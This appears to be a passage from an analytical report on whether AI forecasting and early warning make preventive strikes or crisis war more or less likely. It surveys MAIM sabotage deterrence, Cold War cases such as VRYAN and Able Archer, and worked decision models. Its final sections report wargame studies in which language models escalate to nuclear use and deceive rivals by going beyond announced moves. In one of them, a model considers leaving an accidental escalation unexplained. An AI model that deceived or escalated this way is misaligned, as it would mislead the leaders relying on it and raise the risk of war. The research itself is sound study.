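Accurate warning led American officials to consider war, but they did not start one. A State Department study from October 1963, which the National Security Archive describes, found that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. A few bombs would do much less to help China defeat the United States, which had thousands. In the model's terms, American officials were confident that the weapon was coming, but p′ would be only a little below p, and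 the losses from a war with China would be very large. The wider danger was that other countries would also build nuclear weapons, and bombing China would not have removed that danger permanently.

### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

States don't always wait until a rival is close to a nuclear weapon before they attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, long before Iraq was close to one. Bas and Coe place Iraq's programme clearly in its first stage, because Iraq had not finished a reactor that could produce the material for a bomb. Syria's programme was also in its first stage when Israel attacked it in 2007.

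Israel faced a different deadline, the loading of active fuel at Osirak, after which bombing the reactor could have spread radiation over Baghdad. The cost of attacking, c_D, was about to rise sharply, so Israel had a reason not to wait for better evidence even if the bomb was years away. An adviser that forecast only the date of the first weapon would have missed this reason to act quickly.

The strike also did not settle the matter, whereas the simple model assumes a war would. Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. Bas and Coe follow the conventional view that it would have obtained them if the 1991 Gulf War had not interrupted the work. Israel gained time by destroying the reactor, but the attack may also have made Iraq more determined to get nuclear weapons.

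In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade unless it was stopped. The United States led an invasion the following March, and investigators found that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991 and not revived it. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo's view that the error was part of a decades-old American pattern of overestimating nuclear threats, which can lead to rash decisions. The assessments made in the 1960s, however, were much better.

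The 2003 invasion of Iraq closely resembles the mistaken war in Debs and Monteiro's account. More accurate intelligence would have removed one of the main public arguments for invading. Some was already available. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

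## Would a forecast AI lead provoke sabotage or a strike?

When American officials debated attacking China's nuclear facilities, they knew what a nuclear weapon could do. A government that fears a rival's AI project has to forecast both how far the project will get and what the resulting AI could do. The greatest fear is of superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking. If only one country had it, that country might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or constrain it. A rival that expected this would have a motive for a preventive attack.

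### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this motive in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Rivals would feel threatened even if the leading state lost control of its AI, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them too. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

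For the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance, a rival must discover the project and correctly judge that it is heading for a decisive advantage, in time for sabotage to stop it. The leading state must also expect its rival to notice and act. If the rival overlooks the project, nothing deters the leading state. If the rival mistakes an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance, it may attack for no good reason.

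In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the odds of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but thinks the same logic applies to other pairs.

| Step | Odds | A reason to expect it | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US builds superintelligence | 70% | China will watch American AI closely | The effects of a new technology are harder to predict than its progress is to spy on |
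| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | China would not trust the US with a decisive advantage | China would fear retaliation, and might expect to catch up anyway |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The US might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying the odds of each step gives about a 25% chance that Chinese leaders would foresee their own loss of power, dare to attack, and see the United States give way. Better forecasting would most directly affect the first step. Even if Chinese leaders were certain to foresee their loss of power, the overall chance would rise only to 36%, because they might not dare to attack and the United States might not give way.

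The risk of sabotage or a strike also depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is very fast, China may not notice the danger in time to act, and if it is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Delaney expects China would have time to respond to an advance that takes months or years. Better forecasts could give it time to respond to faster advances too.

### Why promises would carry little weight

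In Delaney's account, advanced AI creates an unusually severe commitment problem. A state that breaks a treaty today can lose trade, allies and reputation, and fear of those losses helps keep it to its commitments. A state with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from other countries' anger. China might be content with an American superintelligence if it could be sure of keeping its independence and sharing in the benefits, but an American promise to that effect would be very hard to enforce once the superintelligence existed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

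Delaney considers building the promise into the AI. Its developers could instruct it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement that lacks this rule. He doubts that the United States would be willing to bind itself this way. China would also need to verify that the AI would refuse.

A state with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney points out that confronting China could reduce US trade and divert resources from rapid economic growth, and that some Chinese nuclear weapons might survive an attack. China would therefore have to forecast American intentions as well as American technology.

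### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines how far this fear might drive states to war. It sets out a framework of variables, applies it to three scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

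Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of the study: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make extreme demands without going to war.

According to that version, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If armies and businesses take years to make use of AI, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

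The finding about monopolies suggests that the leader might attack, a danger that MAIM's usual story of a desperate laggard can obscure. A state that already has AGI would know much more about what AGI could do than a state still trying to build it, and it might also be better able to attack. If a forecast put a rival a year from catching up, the leader might think it had only that year to attack.

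Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the study that informing leaders about AI could make war more likely, because leaders who are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that powerful AI will transform the world, may be more willing to attack. But this depends on what they learn. A government that wrongly expected AGI to bring sudden, permanent dominance would have less reason to attack after receiving an accurate forecast of slow change.

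### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

In the earlier model, a large enough fall in a declining state's chance of winning could outweigh the costs of war. Those costs would be enormous between nuclear powers. Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies the model, argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to change this.

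To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would need either to destroy all of its enemy's usable weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would require thousands of machines and people to work as planned, and the attacker could never test the whole operation. If the strike depended on 1,000 separate steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, protect its communications better and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

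Fearon argues that economic size matters little against nuclear weapons. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the sides bid by accepting greater risks. A country that grew very rich through AGI would still face a rival able to destroy some of its cities. The richer country would also need time to build factories, produce equipment and train forces before it could use new ideas for weapons.

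If Fearon is right, an accurate forecast would show leaders that they have much less to fear from a rival's AGI than many suppose. But he doubts that AI could estimate the odds of a disarming strike well, because there are no real cases to test it on. A government also could not easily check a forecast that its weapons would survive. Fearon accepts that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in an intense crisis, although he thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely.

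Fearon is sceptical of arguments that superintelligence would have almost unlimited powers, since nobody can say what it would be able to do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Fearon's case is strongest against the claim that a lead in AI would soon allow one nuclear power to conquer another, and weaker as a guarantee against abilities that no one has foreseen.

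### Could a rival tell when to strike?

A state that accepted the case for sabotage would still have to decide when to act. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) see no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes dangerous enough to attack. They also doubt that intelligence about its progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and ordinary progress might look like the start of a bid for dominance. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

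They also doubt the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If one side reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it might be able to prevent the strike. A government that believed this could respond to the threat of sabotage by working faster and more secretly.

Delaney agrees that there is no clear line, since a leader could add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to intervene. But he thinks vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more cautious because of it. A rival could also begin with limited sabotage to show that it was serious, leaving time for talks before anything worse happened.

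He also disagrees with the RAND paper about targets, since he thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to disrupt. The difficulty depends largely on how many sites a leading project needs. If it relied on a few, a rival could disrupt it without damaging a whole country's AI industry.

Mazarr's broader objection is that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields. A country might be far ahead in programming but gain little in biology or strategy, where results depend on slow experiments or other people's choices. No country would then suddenly gain complete dominance, and a rival would never have to choose between attacking now and losing everything. Mazarr accepts that leaders might still act rashly if they expected a sudden change.

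Mazarr also thinks MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. The threat of mutual destruction helped keep the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, peace would depend on each side's ability and willingness to strike first at the other's AI.

### Would leaders believe the forecast?

Rendall and colleagues think leaders may not take the danger of a rival's superintelligence seriously enough to attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack also might not stop the rival's project, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. The same disbelief could lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

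Some evidence supports this view. Rendall and colleagues note that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has allowed some exports of advanced AI chips to China. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher and another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expected to make better use of the technology.

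Disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. They think we may already be seeing the early stages, since AI now does a crucial part of AI engineering. They also think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival whose best systems were clearly improving in this way, as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make that decision easier.

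Stokes has argued that the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first. In March 2026 Iran, then in conflict with the United States, attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. That was very different from a preventive attack on a rival's AI project, but it showed that a state at war may be willing to bomb commercial computing sites.

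Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it can do, than on what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a frightened government could still attack. In the same collection, Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already worried. The US government would find this difficult because AI companies have more influence than it does over how people see the technology, and they can attract investment by predicting dramatic results. If an AI adviser learned from those predictions and repeated them, a rival government might treat claims made to attract investors as a warning.

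Mueller doesn't expect AI to prevent wars simply by providing better information. He thinks major wars often begin because clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. But he sees no reason why deterrence should work less well against wars over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

### What a better forecast would change

Suppose a state fears that a rival's AI project will give the rival a decisive advantage, in which case the state would lose everything it has at stake, valued at 1. Attacking the project has a 60% chance of stopping it, but brings an expected loss of 0.2 from retaliation, the risk of a wider war and other harms. The attack is worthwhile if the chance that the project would give the rival a decisive advantage, multiplied by 0.6, is more than 0.2, so the state attacks if it puts that chance above about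 33%. If the expected loss from attacking were more than 0.6, as it easily might be between nuclear powers, no forecast would justify an attack.

Now suppose the rival has a huge new data centre and a small, secretive laboratory. The state thinks there is a 50% chance that the data centre will produce a decisive advantage and a 10% chance that the laboratory will, so it prepares to attack the data centre. Its AI adviser then gives well-founded estimates of 5% for the data centre and 70% for the laboratory. The state calls off an attack that would probably have been a mistake, but it now has a good reason to attack the laboratory.

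Timing can matter as much as the size of the danger. Suppose the state is considering a single project that has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and expects to learn in a year whether it is. The table compares the state's average losses.

| What the state expects over the next year | Loss if it attacks now | Loss if it waits for proof | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack will still have a 60% chance of working | 0.40 | 0.30 | Waits, then attacks half the time |
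| The chance of an attack working will fall to 30% | 0.40 | 0.45 | Attacks now |
| The project will finish before the proof arrives | 0.40 | 0.50 | Attacks now |

If a forecast puts the danger further off than the state feared, the state can wait, and the chance of an attack halves. But the state attacks before it knows whether the project is dangerous if the forecast is that time is running out. The second row shows that a rival can have the same effect by protecting its project, if the state sees the protection coming and can still attack before it is finished.

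The state must also judge whether an attack would work. If it is 70% sure that the project is dangerous, it attacks when the chance of success is 60%. It holds back if its adviser lowers that chance to 20% after finding that the rival could quickly resume the work elsewhere. But an adviser could also find a better way to attack. A state that saw a 25% chance that the project was dangerous would leave it alone if an attack had a 60% chance of success, but would strike if a better plan raised that chance to 90%.

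Fear of retaliation may deter a state less if its own AI is already behind. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The state may also hope to hide its role in a small act of sabotage. AI that identified attackers more reliably would make attacking riskier, even if it gave neither side new information about the targeted project.

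False alarms are a particular problem because sudden breakthroughs would be rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a dangerous breakthrough in any month, and a warning system detects 90% of them.

| False alarms in months without a breakthrough | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of attack each month | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | none | none |
| 1% | 48% | 1.9% | 52% |
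| 0.1% | 90% | 1.0% | 10% |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the state knows that most alarms are wrong and ignores them. At 1%, an alarm is convincing enough to act on, although it is still slightly more likely to be false than real. A much better system prevents most mistaken attacks but not the well-founded ones. A government could measure its system's false alarm rate by running it through quiet years, but not how often the system would catch a real breakthrough, because it would have no past cases to test it on.

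A forecast might also warn that the leading state could lose control of its AI, which would give the rival another reason for sabotage but also give the leader a reason to slow down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds this risk, along with misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, to a set of game models of the race. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread. Delaney similarly expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown.

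### Making an attack less useful

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that would depend less on knowing exactly when AGI will arrive or what it will do. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

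Mazarr's own alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience. States would protect and disperse their AI facilities, gather close intelligence on rivals' progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and pledge restraint. They would rely on their ability to absorb an attack and retaliate rather than on a standing threat to attack first.

In the worked example, if resilience cuts an attack's chance of success from 60% to 30%, the state must be at least 67% sure that the project is dangerous before it attacks, up from 33%. If the chance of success is 20% or lower, an attack isn't worthwhile even when the state is certain of the danger. Resilience therefore discourages attacks prompted by either false alarms or accurate forecasts of a rival's lead. But it is expensive, and Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make their work less efficient unless they are convinced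 of the need.

The transition could be dangerous, since a rival may attack early if it expects its chance of success to fall. A government would lower this risk by building in protection before its AI looked threatening enough to attack. It would also have to abandon part of the logic of MAIM, which depends on projects remaining open to sabotage. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want the United States to stop short of the strongest computer security, so that rivals could see its progress and disrupt it without using missiles. Mueller points out that a country can't protect its AI from attack as fully as possible and also keep it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

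## In a crisis, does AI warning and advice calm leaders or reward striking first?

A government that fears a rival's long-term growth has years to decide what to do. If it thinks the rival may attack this week, it may have only days or minutes, and it may be tempted to attack first. AI could make waiting safer by warning of an attack earlier. But it could also raise false alarms, or help a country find the weapons its rival relies on for retaliation.

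### When each side fears the other's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational rivals could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the paper as a chapter, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each forecast of the other's forecast seems to add a reason to fire first.

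To test this idea, Schelling gives each side a payoff of 1 if there is no war, 0.5 if it surprises a rival that is waiting, −0.5 if the rival surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Even a successful surprise attack is therefore worse than peace. He supposes that each side has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If the rival's chance is 20%, waiting is worth 0.7 on average and attacking 0.4. If it is 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The two choices are equally good at 50%.

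In this game, war starts once an estimate crosses a threshold, rather than through fears that gradually build on each other. If the estimated chance of attacking is below 50% for both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and each knows that the other has none. If the estimate for one side is above 50%, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too. A change in the estimate from 45% to 55% would turn a stable peace into certain war. The threshold falls as surprise becomes more valuable. If the attacker gained 0.9 from a surprise attack and the victim lost 0.9, a 10% chance of attack would be enough to start a war.

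Schelling finds that fears can build on each other when warning systems make mistakes. A government that sees more danger may tell its warning crews to respond to weaker evidence. The crews are then less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and start a war. This puts the rival in more danger, so it accepts weaker evidence too.

Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake, and adds 0.5 percentage points for every point of danger it sees from the other. Both end up at 2%. If they add 0.9 points instead, both end up at 10%. The danger really does grow at every step, so neither side has misjudged the other. AI systems that adjusted their own alarm settings could go through all these steps before any leader noticed.

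### Why warning can make waiting safer

A surprise attack is less rewarding if the victim is likely to see it coming. The table uses Schelling's payoffs, assumes that a warned defender fights on even terms, and leaves out false alarms for now.

| Who has a system that detects 80% of attacks | A attacks first if it puts the chance of an attack by B above | B attacks first if it puts the chance of an attack by A above |
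|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50% | 50% |
| Only A | 83% | 64% |
| Both sides | 90% | 90% |

If only A has the system, both sides become more willing to wait, because A risks less by waiting and B would gain less by attacking.

Schelling concludes that a country can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compares the rivals to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. He argues that if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

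The rivals would also like an agreement to respond less readily to alarms, but this is harder to enforce because each can see the other's radars but not how much evidence the other will demand before it attacks. The same problem applies to an AI system, because its owner could change its alarm threshold without changing anything visible by satellite.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks without one. The system could fairly be called 99% accurate. But over a million weeks, it would detect about 99 of roughly 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

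Detecting every attack would hardly change this figure, because almost all the alarms come from quiet weeks. False alarms would have to fall to about one every 10,000 weeks, or 190 years, for half of all alarms to be right, and to about one every 1,750 years for 90% to be right.

A government could not confirm such a low false-alarm rate by watching the system run. After 20 years without a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% a week. At that rate, only about 3% of alarms would signal a real attack.

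Checking one system against another would help more. If two systems had the error rates in the example and their mistakes were unrelated, an alarm from both would be right about half the time. If a third also agreed, the alarm would be right 99% of the time. But AI systems trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes. If a large military exercise fools all three, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single alarm.

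A crisis also changes the calculation, as the table shows for a system that detects 99% of attacks.

| Chance of attack this week | False alarms in weeks without an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9% |

An alarm that leaders could safely ignore in quiet times is much more convincing when an attack is more likely. But rivals in a crisis also move troops, cancel leave and disperse aircraft, often for defensive reasons. If this activity raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, only 9% of alarms are right. A leader who judged the system by its peacetime error rate would then trust it too much.

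An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cautious response, such as moving leaders to shelters or sending bombers to other airfields. But the rival's warning system may flag these precautions as signs of an attack.

### The Soviet computer model

The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to help judge whether the United States might attack it. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, published in The National Interest, dates the program to 1979. The main account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015.

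The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, managed VRYAN, a program that compared Soviet and American strength on a scale that set American power at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60. The program was meant to warn when the Soviet Union's relative strength had fallen so far that a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review as saying that the program used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet leaders depended on it heavily.

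VRYAN treated two different dangers as one. A fall in relative strength might give the declining side a long-term motive for preventive war, but it is weak evidence that the other side will attack this month. The program's designers also had no past nuclear attacks to show them how much weight each element deserved, so they could not have known how often its warnings would be right, however many elements they included.

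Its data were also unreliable. In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack, and began a collection effort known as RYAN (CIA, 1997). Officers abroad had orders to look for these signs, so they were likely to report whatever they found. The American review also reports that some double agents working for the United States had passed on material that could be read as evidence of plans for a preemptive attack. American intelligence may therefore have added to Soviet fears that it was failing to notice.

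Soviet leaders also expected to have very little time. New radars and satellites had lengthened their warning of an attack by American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30, but in late 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe. By Soviet calculations, these cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The calculations assumed a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the missile's actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany.

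That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises.

The American officers running the exercise saw evidence of the alert and did nothing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they had decided correctly, but by instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean. If they had raised their own alert in reply, each side would have given the other stronger evidence that it was about to attack.

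Historians and officials have disagreed about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts wrote in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. The Archive also notes that other documents suggest some Soviet leaders exaggerated their fear to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe. The 1990 review and the CIA's later study both concluded that the fear was largely genuine. The KGB built VRYAN because it was already worried, so the program can't have been the only source of the fear, but it probably strengthened it.

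The review mainly criticized how American analysts had reported their forecast. In 1984 they twice told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the analysts should have presented several explanations, with the probability of each and the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose there was a 75% chance that the Soviet warnings were propaganda and a 25% chance that they were sincere. A forecaster who had to pick one explanation would do better to pick propaganda. But if the United States mistook real fear for propaganda, it might hold another provocative exercise and start a nuclear war. The opposite mistake would do much less harm. An AI adviser that reported only the most likely explanation would therefore repeat the analysts' mistake, even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

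### Days of warning

The US military has tested whether AI can provide much earlier warning. In its Global Information Dominance Experiments, software searched data from satellites, radars and other sensors for changes in rivals' activity. After the third experiment, in July 2021, General Glen VanHerck, who led US Northern Command, said the software could give commanders days of warning rather than minutes or hours. One possible sign was an unusual number of cars parked at a rival's base. VanHerck said the military already collected much of this data, but people were not analysing it quickly enough.

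A leader who has days to decide can ask the rival what it is doing, move vulnerable forces or publish the evidence, and does not have to choose immediately between attacking and risking a surprise attack. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that during the Cold War, having hours to make decisions helped keep smaller wars from drawing the great powers into direct conflict. They worry that AI will shorten this time. AI could warn leaders earlier and still leave them less time to decide if their rivals also used it to act faster.

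Earlier signs are also usually more ambiguous. A full car park may mean an attack, an exercise or an inspection, and a rival may prepare for war before its leader has decided whether to fight. VanHerck's claim was about how soon the software detected a change. To use its warnings well, a commander would also need to know how often the same change occurs when no attack follows.

### If AI can find the weapons

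Warning is less urgent for a country whose weapons would survive an attack, because it can wait until it is certain and still retaliate. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted the United States to have such weapons partly to reduce the danger of war by accident or false alarm.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this protection is weakening. Their article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) explains that countries protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as in concrete missile silos, or by hiding them, as with submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. Better sensors and faster data processing are making weapons harder to hide, and AI could speed this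 up by searching far more images and sonar recordings than people can.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival can destroy any launcher it finds. If the rival has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, about ten will survive on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of finding each launcher rises to 99%, only one will survive on average, and the chance that none will is 37%. When tracking is already good, a small improvement can therefore greatly increase the rival's chance of destroying every launcher.

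The country can respond by moving its launchers more often, using decoys, jamming sensors or building more launchers. With 200 launchers, the chance that none survive falls from 37% to 13%. The calculation also assumes that the rival's failures are unrelated, but one successful decoy design might save many launchers at once. An attacker would still take an enormous risk, which is one reason Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI.

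Other responses would protect the weapons but make war by mistake more likely. A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may plan to launch them as soon as it detects one, or allow local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. A false alarm might then start a nuclear war, where a country with more secure weapons could wait it out. A rival's better tracking could have this effect even if the rival did not intend to attack.

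The same satellites may provide both warning and targets. A system that detects mobile launchers leaving their garages can warn of a possible attack, but it also shows its owner where to aim. A government can't easily prove that it will use the system only for warning.

### AI models in simulated crises

AI may also advise leaders on how to respond to a warning. Researchers have studied this mainly by asking language models to play the leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two studies from 2024, which used models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the crisis was described.

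In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose its actual move. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, which Payne placed on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

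At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules encouraged this behaviour. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. If only one side launched an all-out nuclear war, it could win outright. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of that scenario, the only time any model deliberately did so. Its choice mostly reflects what it had been told. The frequency of nuclear attacks in these games is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend one.

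The forecasts tell us more, because Payne could compare them with what the rival did next.

| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Most forecasts were fairly close, but some of the worst errors came when they mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. Gemini forecast a conventional attack on what turned out to be the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, the opponent's habit of bluffing had made it easy to predict for most of the game. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide a real attack but still forecast only a threat, and the opponent's last move came as a surprise.

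Accurate forecasts could also encourage aggression. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents came to predict this and escalated safely, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. In the bargaining model, a side demands more when it knows its rival will give way.

The models also deceived each other. When Claude's actions stopped short of setting off a nuclear weapon, they matched what it had announced 84% of the time. When it chose actions in the next part of the scale, from a nuclear test to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An adviser that judged Claude's honesty from minor incidents would have trusted it even as it became less reliable.

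Payne also added accidents, which occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might think it unpredictable, and that this could be useful. In a real crisis, an adviser that reasoned this way might recommend leaving a dangerous mistake unexplained.

### Deadlines and other details of the question

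GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. The median of its most severe actions rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). It won six of its eight games with deadlines against other models. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because these games also used different scenarios, some of which described threats to the nation's survival.

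In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used a simpler experiment that can separate such influences. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether to invade another country, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment used five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. The model answered each of the 640 versions 100 times, and its average score was 35.

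Raising the chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to 70% or more added about 23 points, three times the effect of reducing expected military deaths from at least 10,000 to no more than 1,000. High public support for war added about 26 points, while saying that the opportunity to act was closing added only one. So if one AI system forecast the chance of victory and another gave the advice, an overconfident forecast could greatly change the recommendation.

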